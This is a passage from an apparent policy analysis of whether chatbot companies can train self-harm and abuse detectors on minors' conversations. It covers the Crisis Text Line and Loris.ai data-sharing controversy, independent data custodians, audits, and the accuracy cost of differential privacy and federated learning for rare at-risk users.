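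Both studies measured what teenagers said they would do, and people don't always do what they say. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney looked at actual behaviour and found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after newspapers revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. But reading about terrorism is quite different from seeking comfort, and a desperate teenager may care less about who is watching.

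In an experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), adults talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Researchers told some that a person controlled it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly. Some teenagers may likewise confide in chatbots because they believe no person is listening, and they could become less open if they thought an official might read their words.

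None of these studies tested how people react when they learn that someone may use their conversations to improve a detector. The effect could be small, because companies already scan conversations and may alert parents, which probably worries teenagers more than training does. Many teenagers might not notice the change, but an authority could not rely on that. It would have to tell the public what it was collecting, and one leaked conversation could make the practice widely known.

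Legislators could test the effect of the proposed notice before creating an exception. A company could show the notice to a random group of users, without yet sharing anyone's conversations, and compare that group with everyone else on the share of users its detector and reviewers found to be at risk. If the share were close to one-fifteenth lower in the group that saw the notice, the exception would probably do more harm than good.

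## Could a learning health system govern the use of these conversations?

A learning health system is a care organisation that routinely checks its own records to see whether changes in care work, under standing rules instead of project-by-project consent. For example, a hospital that changes how it treats infections can check whether fewer patients die, and few people would expect it to ask every patient first. A learning health system is a form of governance, so adopting one would not excuse a chatbot company from COPPA, Adam's Law or the GDPR. But even a company that can argue retraining is necessary has to show that people can trust it with the conversations, and this kind of governance might help with that.

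### What the model asks of hospitals and patients

The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, set out the idea in a 2007 report. It wanted discovery to be "a natural outgrowth of patient care", in a definition quoted in *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*. In 2013, the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues proposed an ethics framework for such systems, with seven obligations:

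1. respect patients' rights and dignity
2. respect clinicians' judgements
3. give each patient the best possible care
4. spare patients any risk or inconvenience that their treatment does not require
5. reduce unfair differences in health between groups
6. keep learning in ways that improve care
7. contribute to the common purpose of improving care and health systems

The last obligation is unusual because it applies to patients too, while research ethics has traditionally treated taking part in research as generous but optional. The reasoning is that all patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so they owe something to later ones. According to *What makes public health studies ethical?*, the duty covers only learning that is part of the patient's own care, and only under certain conditions. Letting a hospital study existing records is a much smaller contribution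 than trying an experimental drug.

The case for doing without separate consent rests on the claim that research and care are hard to tell apart. *Towards a national genomics medicine service*, following Kass and colleagues, notes that care, like research, involves systematic data collection and exposes patients to risk, sometimes because nobody has tested a traditional treatment. It then seems odd to require a consent form for comparing two standard treatments when a doctor may choose between them out of habit. Kass and Faden also argue that research ethics has reduced respect for patients to informed consent. *Genomic testing in healthcare* explains that, in their view, hospitals owe patients a say in what the system studies, openness about the studies under way, and proof that the results improve care.

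If research resembles care, hospitals could supervise care more closely instead of supervising research less. *What makes public health studies ethical?* endorses much of the framework but rejects calls to exempt such work from ethics review. Reviews from the late 2010s also found little practical experience to learn from. *Human Microbiome and Learning Healthcare Systems* described fully integrated systems as largely theoretical. *Architectural frameworks* found that few systems explicitly addressed ethics and that experts had not agreed on which kinds of learning need oversight.

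### Which premises fit a chatbot company?

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot for help with an essay and ends up telling it that she hurts herself. The company owes her no clinical duty of care, and no clinician is involved. Adam's Law even requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

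The patient's duty to contribute is therefore hard to apply to her. She did not come for treatment and is not getting any, so she owes nothing in return for care. She may benefit from a detector that other people's conversations improved, which could create a weaker obligation, but that is a lot to ask of a 14-year-old who never chose to join a health system.

Hospitals can make money from patient records, but a chatbot company could use a teenager's conversation to improve both its detector and its main product. Examples of how lonely teenagers talk could help it build a chatbot that keeps them talking for longer.

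The framework's obligations on institutions apply much better here. A company that promises to alert parents ought to find out how often its detector fails, and whether it fails boys more often than girls. The framework therefore supports a duty to learn, but it doesn't entitle the company to use teenagers' conversations. Without consent, the company would need to give teenagers another reason to trust it, such as rules it cannot change by itself.

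### What Crisis Text Line learned from real conversations

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteer counsellors have texted with people in crisis, including minors, since 2013. It fits the learning health system model better than a chatbot company does, because people contact it for help.

The technology researcher danah boyd was a founding director of the helpline. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) recalls that the helpline wanted to use people's texts to train its counsellors. Its terms of service allowed this, but boyd knew that nobody in crisis would read them. Even so, boyd concluded that using the texts without explicit consent was ethical and that refusing to use them would be unethical, because better counsellors would help the next person. For the same reason, the helpline also used texts for triage, which means deciding whom to answer first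 when there are too few counsellors.

At first, the triage system looked for 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. Engineers then trained a model on the opening messages of people whom counsellors later judged to be at high risk. Existing tools did not suit the task because most relied on formal language. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate, according to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. A later version drew on 65 million messages. It identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk, and the helpline could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*.

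These gains are real, but they came from comparing a trained model with a list of words, so they don't show how much better the model was than one trained on donated or synthetic conversations would have been. The reduction in missed cases was also modest. For every 100 high-risk people the word list missed, the first model missed 87. Real messages reduced false alarms more than missed cases, as the donated conversations did in *YouthSafe*.

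The helpline's counsellors also asked people directly about suicidal thoughts, plans and timing, as *Text Psychometrics* describes, and recorded their judgement after the conversation. This gave engineers a label based on the person's own answers. A chatbot company has far more conversations, but usually has to guess from the text alone whether the writer was at risk.

### How the conversations reached Loris.ai

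In February 2016, Crisis Text Line invited university researchers to apply for access to its conversations. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme's safeguards. A 15-member data ethics committee helped review the applications, and each team needed approval from its university's ethics board. Staff removed names and other identifying details and gave each team only the data it needed. The researchers worked on a remote computer with copying and exporting switched off, and staff checked their results before release.

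The programme excluded projects that aimed to make money, and the helpline's website promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever." But that promise had disappeared from the site by the end of July 2017, according to a former volunteer's timeline in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024). In August, the helpline told the committee that it would close the programme. Loris.ai, a for-profit company with the same chief executive as the helpline, was formed in November, and in January 2018 it obtained a licence to use the helpline's de-identified conversations.

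The board was worried about money. Mashable reported that the helpline's income in 2017 was only $2.6 million. The directors had refused to sell the data outright, but they let the founder start a company, Loris.ai, to teach the helpline's skills to businesses, and the helpline kept a stake in it. The data agreement, modelled on the one for researchers, gave the company controlled access to scrubbed conversations. In voting for the plan, boyd hoped that spreading these skills would leave fewer people needing a crisis line. Loris.ai went on to sell software for customer-service agents and advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

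Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and the public was furious. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on 31 January and asked Loris.ai to delete the data, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Trujillo (2025), the helpline's chief executive, says in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that Loris.ai had not accessed any data since early 2020 and that the helpline made no money from the relationship. Since 2023, an ethics board has overseen the helpline's in-house research.

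### Which safeguard failed?

The critics' main complaint was that the limit on what the conversations could be used for had failed, not that security was weak. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had once praised how the helpline handled data for academic research, but it argued that no amount of scrubbing could make commercial use of these conversations acceptable.

The ethics committee could not enforce that limit. The helpline's chief data scientist chaired it, the helpline's leaders decided whether to accept its recommendations, and its work concerned academic research. *Authors' Reply* (Pisani, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a response to Reierson, states that nobody on the committee knew about Loris.ai and that the company was founded after the research pilot had ended.

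In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025), who edits the journal that published both papers, thinks the helpline's worst mistake may have been promising never to share data commercially and then changing the policy. The helpline could do this because it had made the promise only on its own website, and nobody outside could enforce it. The directors who approved the change were also responsible for keeping the helpline solvent.

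The British helpline Shout used Crisis Text Line's software and shared anonymised data with it, but their agreement allowed Crisis Text Line to use the data only to provide and improve that software. Shout told the BBC that its data had not gone to Loris.ai. One example cannot prove much, but it suggests that a limit on data use is safer when another organisation can enforce it.

### A stronger version for detectors

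A chatbot company could give the conversations to a custodian, an independent organisation, such as a university, charity or public agency, that holds the data and controls who uses them. The company would delete any copies it had kept for training, and a regulator could enforce the agreement. Any new use would apply only to conversations that took place after the change was announced, a rule that would have prevented Crisis Text Line from licensing its older conversations.

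For children under 13, COPPA may treat a truly independent custodian as a third party, so parents would have to consent separately to the disclosure of their children's conversations. A contractor that worked only for the company might avoid the need for separate consent, but the company could overrule it more easily.

The custodian would keep the conversations in a secure environment. Engineers would send in their code and never take conversations out, much as the helpline's researchers worked on its remote computer. A detector is harder to check than a researcher's results, because staff can read a table of percentages before releasing it but can't interpret the millions of numbers that may make up a detector. The custodian would have to attack the detector to see whether it revealed who was in the training data, and release it only if the attack failed.

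The agreement would permit three uses: training detectors for self-harm and abuse, setting their thresholds, and testing them. It would rule out everything else, including advertising and training the chatbot. The same limits would have to apply to the finished detector, because a company could otherwise use it to find lonely users who might pay for a subscription. When Crisis Text Line cut ties with Loris.ai, it required the company to return or delete the data. Trujillo does not mention the software that Loris.ai had already built with that data.

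A board would approve each project and could stop it. Its members would include young people, parents, clinicians and privacy experts, and the company would have no vote. Teenagers and parents would sometimes disagree, especially about abuse at home, so the board would need several young members who felt able to argue. Board members would not read conversations. They would have the right to see every agreement involving the data, because the helpline's committee did not know about a deal and so could not object to it.

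Deletion dates could be set fairly early. If the service in the earlier example were only for teenagers, its detector would correctly flag 1,350 at-risk users a week, so the custodian could collect 10,000 examples in under eight weeks. But only 12% of flagged users would be at risk, so trained readers would have to go through the conversations of about 84,000 flagged users to find those 10,000. At five minutes per user, that would take 7,000 hours, and about 74,000 of those users would not be at risk.

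Finally, the custodian would publish the detector's recall and precision for minors, along with every use it had approved or refused. It would also publish how well a detector developed without minors' conversations performed. If the two detectors performed equally well, the company would no longer have a good reason to use those conversations, and the custodian would delete them.

### What would Adam's Law audits catch?

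Adam's Law requires independent audits, but they are much less demanding than this. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the limits on using children's data take effect. After that, a company needs an audit every two years, and before any major update that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many smaller companion apps.

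A related law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, and they may not audit a company if a financial or other tie would compromise their independence.

| | Audit under Adam's Law | Independent custodian |
|---|---|---|
| When do outsiders check? | Usually every two years | Before each new use |
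| What can they examine? | Documents needed for the audit | Conversations, code and the detector |
| Can they block a use? | No, but the attorney general can go to court | Yes |
| What does the public see? | A high-level summary | Recall, precision and every approved use |

An auditor must describe how the company complies with the limits on children's data, so an audit should eventually reveal a deal like the one with Loris.ai. But the Loris.ai licence came less than six months after the helpline's promise disappeared. An auditor who visited every two years might not have discovered the deal until long after the data had been used.

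The audits reveal less about whether a detector works. The auditor's report must include the tests a company ran on its safety measures, which could cover the detector, but GovBuddy's copy of the law contains no requirement to measure or publish recall. The company may also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict what they copy. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general establish a process for qualified researchers, according to the California Legislature, but the final law doesn't include one.

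The two approaches could work together. A custodian knows what happens to the conversations it holds, but not whether the company secretly kept copies. An auditor could look for those copies.

### Speed, coverage and trust

Secure access can be slow. The first researchers approved by Crisis Text Line waited about nine months for their data, and later ones waited about three. Teenagers' slang could change in that time. Much of the delay came from building the system and preparing separate data for each team. A learning health system has a clear advantage over project-by-project review here, because a custodian could move faster by approving a routine once and then reviewing only changes to it.

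The helpline's pilot cost about $900,000 and supported 20 teams, or about $45,000 each. The helpline dropped that version because it cost too much and distracted staff from their main work. A company with a billion users could easily afford it, but smaller companies might have to share a custodian.

The arrangement could cover teenagers who would never have given consent, if the law allowed it. But the custodian would still receive few examples of people the detector misses. Crisis lines could help a little by supplying the kind of label that Crisis Text Line had. If a teenager contacted one after using a chatbot, a counsellor could ask permission to send the custodian a risk assessment. Users should also be able to withdraw their conversations, as they can at Crisis Text Line by texting DELETE, although this would again remove the conversations of some of the people with most to hide.

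Loss of trust is the hardest harm to estimate. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks whether people would have kept texting if the helpline had told them that their words would help a company build customer-service tools. The helpline's own totals give a rough idea of what happened after the news came out. It had held about 1.7 million conversations by January 2018, 6.7 million by early 2022 and nearly 10 million by January 2025, or about 1.25 million a year before the news and 1.1 million a year after it.

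People clearly did not abandon the helpline, but these figures can't rule out a smaller loss. The pandemic increased demand in the earlier period, and a count of conversations cannot show what people chose not to mention. Even a small loss would matter, because in the earlier example losing one in fifteen at-risk users was enough to cancel the benefit of including everyone. Eysenbach cites research showing that people distrust commercial uses of health data more than pure research. A custodian that barred commercial uses would therefore probably lose less trust than a company acting alone, though a company should test this before relying on it.

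All three drawbacks are smaller if the custodian holds conversations only for testing. Testing needs far fewer conversations than training, a three-month delay matters less, and only the results have to leave the secure environment. A company could start with testing, and ask the board for permission to train on minors' conversations only if the tests showed that detectors built without them miss substantially more children.

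## What does differential privacy cost a detector of rare events?

A custodian that let engineers train a detector on minors' conversations would have to ensure that nobody could use the detector to identify the minors. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the detector, even with methods not yet invented. The custodian could also test the detector by attacking it before release, but a failed attack shows only that one method did not work. Engineers get differential privacy's guarantee by adding random noise during training. The noise tends to do the most damage to what a model learns from small groups, and at-risk users are a very small group.

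### What the guarantee promises

Training a detector involves chance, so the same data could produce many different detectors. If the training is differentially private, any given detector is almost equally likely to result with or without a particular girl's data.

Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

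Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) say delta should be no more than one divided by the size of the dataset. For a service with a million users, that is one in a million.

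Suppose that a classmate thinks there is a 1% chance that the girl's conversation was among the at-risk training examples, and then studies the detector. Leaving delta aside, the guarantee limits how confident the classmate can become:

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence, starting from 1% | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 52% |
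| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone would not stop an attacker from turning a vague suspicion into near certainty. Real attacks are usually much less successful than the theoretical limit allows, but how much less is uncertain. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes the practical protection for large language models as unclear, especially across different methods of fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a new task).

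The US standards agency NIST treats an epsilon of 1 or less as strong privacy, according to *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025). Many experiments use values between 3 and 10 because lower values degrade performance too much. Engineers can measure this loss, but *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* argues that choosing epsilon is a policy decision. For a self-harm detector, the custodian's board would make that decision.

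After training, the detector can score any number of new messages without weakening the guarantee for the people it was trained on. But each new training run on the same people's data weakens that guarantee. If a company retrained monthly at an epsilon of 3, simple addition would give a total of 36 after a year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows. Deleting old conversations helps only partly, because a teenager who keeps using the chatbot keeps supplying new ones.

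### How private training works

In ordinary training, engineers show the model a batch of labelled examples. For each example, they compute a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's internal numbers (its parameters) that would bring its score closer to the label. They average the gradients, adjust the model and repeat thousands of times.

The standard private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the software does the following:

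1. It draws a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit, C, to exactly that length.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where engineers choose σ.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the model.
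6. It adds the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stops when the total reaches the budget.

For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, the adjustment is proportional to:

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Clipping keeps any single example from changing the model by more than a known amount, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Without clipping, one very unusual conversation could change the model too much for the noise to hide.

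### One message or everything a user wrote?

The definition above protects a person, but many experiments protect only individual pieces of text. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that this protects people unevenly when some contribute more text than others.

Suppose the girl wrote 40 messages about hurting herself, and training protects each message with an epsilon of 1. If an attacker wants to know whether *any* of her messages were in the training data, the epsilon rises to 40, which gives her no protection. A user who mentioned self-harm once would still have an epsilon of 1, so the teenagers who confide most would get the least protection.

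Chua and colleagues study two remedies. With group privacy, engineers cap how many messages each user contributes and add enough noise to cover all of them. If the cap is five, each message needs an epsilon of about 0.2 for the user to have an epsilon of 1. With user-wise DP-SGD, the software combines all of a user's messages into a single gradient before clipping it, so a user with 40 messages has no more influence than a user with one.

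A self-harm detector needs user-level differential privacy, which covers all of a person's conversations together, because an attacker would want to know whether a particular teenager was at risk. This guarantee protects only the people whose data the company trained on. If three friends of a girl discuss her self-harm with the chatbot, the guarantee covers each friend separately, but the detector could still learn something about her that appears in all three friends' conversations.

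### Why rare cases suffer

In the service with a million weekly users, 1,500 are at risk, so a random batch of 10,000 users contains about 15 at-risk users. In this example, the clipping limit and σ are both 1, and each user contributes one gradient.

If the gradients from all 15 at-risk users pointed in the same direction, their sum would have a length of at most 15. The noise in that direction would typically be about 1, so the model could learn from them. But people express distress in different ways. If the 15 gradients pointed in unrelated directions, each would have a length of at most 1, and noise of about the same size would hide it. Noise does not hide the gradients from the 9,985 safe users, because thousands of those gradients point in similar directions.

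Indirect distress is even harder to learn to detect. In an earlier example, 300 of the 1,500 at-risk users were hiding their distress from their parents. A batch would contain about three of them. Noise that hides one person will also come close to hiding three, so the model would have the most trouble learning from these users, even though they are the most important ones for it to learn about.

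Clipping makes this worse. A model gets rare examples wrong more often, so their gradients tend to be longer and lose more when the software shortens them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. They then measured how many test images of each digit the model recognised, which is its recall for that digit:

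| Training method | Recall for the rare digit 8 | Recall for the common digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 99% |
| Private training, epsilon 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone reduced recall for the 8s to 93%, as did noise alone, but the two together reduced it much further. After 60 passes through the data, the gradients for the 8s still had an average length of about 110, and the software was clipping them to a length of 1. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model could not learn to recognise it at all at an epsilon below 10.

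This loss is easy to miss if you look only at overall accuracy. If a self-harm detector lost 20 percentage points of recall, as the model did for the 8s, the service in the example would miss 300 more at-risk people a week. The detector's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, because so few users are at risk.

Later experiments found similar effects, although digits are very different from teenagers' conversations. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) varied a minority group's share of the data from 30% down to 0.1%, slightly below the 0.15% in the example. At 0.1%, the disparity between the groups reached 19% in one setting and 52% in another. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for an under-represented class and by 7 for the others.

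The same work also found that, on two datasets about people, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. Its explanation is that the loss also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complicated each group's data are. A small group that is easy to recognise may lose little. Private training might therefore reduce a detector's accuracy much less for teenagers who say outright that they want to die than for those who only hint at it.

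Rare groups can also get weaker privacy. The overall epsilon caps everyone's privacy loss, but some people's actual loss is well below that limit. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimated this loss for different groups and found that groups for which the model was less accurate generally had weaker privacy too. In a collection of photographs, the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats, the class the model recognised least well, than for cars.

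### The number of at-risk people matters more than their share

In *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple case in which a detector has to find the best dividing line between two groups. Their formula for the detector's error has two parts, one from the limited sample and one from the privacy noise. If the number of at-risk people falls to a quarter while the number of safe people stays the same, the error from the limited sample roughly doubles, while the error from the privacy noise roughly quadruples.

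When at-risk people are very rare, the error due to privacy depends almost entirely on the number of at-risk people and very little on the number of safe people. A service with ten times as many users and the same prevalence would have about a tenth of that error. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a service with a billion users has 1.5 million at-risk users a week, enough to make private training plausible, while a small companion app might have only a few dozen.

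But people have to label these examples. By the earlier estimate, readers would need about 7,000 hours to find 10,000 at-risk users among the people the detector flags. If private training needed 100,000 at-risk users to match the recall of ordinary training, finding them would take about 70,000 hours. The custodian would then be showing its readers ten times as many children's conversations in order to stop the detector from revealing any of them.

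### What reduces the loss?

Increasing the batch size from 10,000 to 100,000 users raises the number of at-risk users in each batch from about 15 to 150, without requiring more noise to hide any one person. However, the software draws each person more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster unless engineers add noise or train for fewer steps. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap between rare and common digits but increased epsilon. Larger batches also need more computing power because the software has to clip every gradient separately.

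A model that has already learned English through pretraining on public text has much less to learn from private conversations. Early private versions of BERT, a widely used language model, classified text well only at an epsilon of 100 or more, according to *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022). Researchers later got good results under much stricter privacy limits by choosing better training settings and making the new task resemble the original training. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes large language models fine-tuned at epsilons of 3 and 8. In medicine, Mohammadi and colleagues found that pretraining was often necessary, and they cite models that learned nothing useful when private training started from scratch.

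Pretraining helps most if the public text resembles what teenagers write to chatbots, but public posts about self-harm may also come from distressed teenagers. Differential privacy in the later stage doesn't protect the people who wrote those posts. Basu, Singha Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models*, note that someone with a public Twitter account can later make it private, by which time researchers may already have a copy of the tweets.

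DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so training fewer parameters reduces the total noise. With the settings in the example, the total length of the noise is about 10,500 when training 109 million parameters and about 39 when training 1,538. Engineers can therefore train only a small part at the end of a pretrained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly restricts the changes to a small set of directions. Training only the final part works only if the pretrained model can already represent the difference between a joke and a disclosure, because such a small part can't add much that is new.

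Engineers often rebalance a dataset by copying the rare cases until both groups are the same size. This severely weakens differential privacy, because Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of copies. In the example, each at-risk user would need about 665 extra copies, which would raise an epsilon of 1 to about 666.

Engineers can give at-risk examples more weight instead. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the software clips each gradient after weighting it. But clipping also means the 15 at-risk users can still push the model by no more than 15 in total, so weighting reduces the safe users' influence without making the at-risk users stand out more from the noise. Leaving out most of the safe users has the same limitation, because the custodian still has only 1,500 at-risk people to learn from.

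Rosenblatt and colleagues tested several approaches on eight small data tables, in which the common class was between 8.6 and 130 times as large as the rare one. Among the private methods, a simple weighted model ranked best on average for recall, and a weighted neural network, the type of model most text detectors use, ranked worst. Private synthetic data did best on most other measures, but it works only for tables with few columns.

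### Results on mental-health and abuse text

Basu and colleagues trained language models on two sets of tweets, one related to depression and the other to sexual harassment. Each training set had fewer than 3,000 tweets. Training BERT with differential privacy at an epsilon of 5 reduced its accuracy from 76% to 45% on the depression tweets and from 84% to 51% on the harassment tweets.

These results show that private training can fail badly on small datasets, but they don't reliably measure how much it worsens a detector. Accuracy on the depression tweets had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across three runs. It was also higher at an epsilon of 0.5 than at 5, even though 0.5 is the stricter setting and adds more noise. The models had probably learned very little at either setting. Basu and colleagues do not report recall, so their results don't show how many people the models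 missed.

Karpontinis and Soufleri (2025) got much better results in *DP-CARE* by training fewer parameters. They started with MentalBERT, a model pretrained on posts about mental health, and trained only 1,538 of its 109 million parameters to recognise stress in Reddit posts. The dataset had 3,553 posts, about half of which showed stress, and epsilon was 2.85.

Recall rose from 82% with ordinary training to about 87% with private training. (The headline figure is 88.7%, but 86.7%, from a more detailed table, fits the other results better.) Karpontinis and Soufleri suggest that the noise stopped the model from relying too heavily on particular words. But the private model also wrongly flagged 39% of the posts that didn't express stress, while the published figures imply about 24% for the ordinary model.

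In the example service, that change would find about 70 more at-risk people a week and flag about 150,000 more safe ones, or more than 2,000 for each extra person found. Lowering the threshold in the earlier example added 133 false flags per extra person found. Noise seems to have made this model more likely to flag everything, rather than better at recognising stress. A fair test would compare the two models' recall at the same false-positive rate.

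The experiment also protected single posts instead of whole users, and posts showing stress were not rare. It does show that privately training a small final part of the model is practical, since this took only about 1% longer than ordinary training.

*Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) applied differential privacy to each user's data as a whole. The study divided a collection of normal and abusive tweets among 628 simulated users with 100 tweets each, half of them abusive, and simulated training on the users' own devices. It measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random abusive tweet higher than a random normal one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

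AUC can make a serious loss look mild, because a self-harm detector has to work at a very low false-positive rate. The table below estimates what the reported figures would mean for the example service at a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming that the scores of at-risk and safe users follow bell curves of equal width.

| Privacy | Reported AUC | Estimated recall | At-risk people found each week |
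|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 85% | 19% | 292 |
| Epsilon 5 | 80% | 13% | 192 |
| Epsilon 3 | 75% | 8% | 127 |

This detector was already far too weak for the job, but losing five points of AUC would still mean finding about a third fewer people. At an epsilon of 1.5, the AUC was about 20% lower than without noise, and training became unstable at stricter settings. The study included only 628 users, so a large company could expect to do much better.

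Few studies report recall for a rare group at several levels of privacy. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) does so for heart disease. About 17% of its patients were at high risk, and the model found 78% of them at an epsilon of about 13.4 but only 65% at about 6.6. If a self-harm detector lost the same 13 percentage points, it would miss 195 more people a week, on top of the 150 that the original detector misses. At-risk people are also more than a hundred times rarer among chatbot users than high-risk patients were in that study.

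Mohammadi and colleagues found that, across medicine, performance often stayed acceptable at an epsilon of about 10, particularly for medical images, but often fell substantially at an epsilon of about 1. Only a few of the studies checked whether performance fell more for some groups of patients than for others. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*, recommend private training for mental-health models but warn that it often makes unfairness worse. They add that models tend to leak unusual examples most readily, and that small mental-health collections contain many such examples.

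None of these experiments measures how much recall a self-harm detector loses when a large service trains it with user-level differential privacy at realistic prevalence, which is what a company would most need to know. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed formulas that relate a private language model's performance to computing power and the strength of the privacy guarantee. Similar formulas for detectors would let a custodian estimate the loss of recall before deciding whether to train on minors' conversations.

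### Counting is much cheaper

Suppose the service wants to publish how many of its users were at risk in a particular week. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to hide whether any one person was counted. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a scale of 1 divided by epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published figure would be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. For a count of 1,500, that error is trivial.

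Privacy noise reduces accuracy much more in training than in counting because training involves thousands of steps, each with noise in every parameter, while a count is one number computed once. Each additional count does add to the privacy loss, however. If the service published a count every week and wanted a total epsilon of 1 for the year, simple addition would leave an epsilon of 1/52 for each week. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74, or 5% of the count. The weekly count would still be accurate enough to show whether the number of at-risk users had doubled, and California's suicide-prevention office asks for only one report a year.

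Testing a detector is also mostly counting. Suppose a custodian has 120 labelled at-risk cases and the detector flags 108 of them, a recall of 90%. If the custodian added noise to the numbers of flagged and missed cases at an epsilon of 1, the measured recall would typically change by about one percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about five points that comes from the small sample.

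A custodian could help engineers set the threshold in a similar way. It could sort labelled users into 100 bands by score and publish a noisy count for each band. Each user falls into only one band, so the total epsilon would still be 1. Engineers could then estimate recall and false positives at any threshold without seeing a conversation, although the custodian's readers would still have to do the labelling.

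### The conversations are still used

Differential privacy limits what a finished detector reveals about the conversations it was trained on. It does not delete those conversations or prevent their reuse, and in ordinary DP-SGD the company or custodian still gathers them in one place. A company that trains this way is still using children's data and has to meet the same requirements under Adam's Law, COPPA and the GDPR as it would without differential privacy.

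Differential privacy could help with some narrower legal questions. In Europe, a small user-level epsilon would be good evidence that the detector is anonymous. At an epsilon of 8, the company would have to rely much more on the results of privacy attacks on the detector to show this. Differential privacy would also count as a safeguard when a European company argues that retraining is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

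Differential privacy could also make withdrawal of consent easier to handle. If a teenager withdraws after the company has trained a detector with an epsilon of 1, the detector is already close to what it might have been without her, so there is less reason to replace it immediately. But privacy noise would probably not protect a company that had no right to the data. When the FTC made WW destroy its algorithms, the complaint was about how WW had collected children's data, not about what the algorithms might reveal.

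## Can a detector learn from conversations that stay where they are?

Even with differential privacy, a company or custodian normally has to gather conversations in one place to train on them. Federated learning instead trains the detector wherever the conversations already are, so someone who broke into the company's servers would find no training collection to steal. But the company would still be using the conversations, and it would have to train on text that its staff can't read, label or check.

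### How the training works

The phones or organisations that hold the conversations are called clients. In the usual arrangement, which AEPD's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) sets out, training goes like this:

1. A central server sends the current detector to a group of clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own conversations.
3. Each client sends back an update, which lists the changes to its copy's parameters.
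4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared detector.
5. The server sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats until the detector is good enough.

The most common method, federated averaging, gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k trained on nₖ examples and all the clients together trained on N, then:

new parameters = Σ (nₖ / N) × parameters from client k

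A phone with 30 conversations therefore counts three times as much as a phone with 10.

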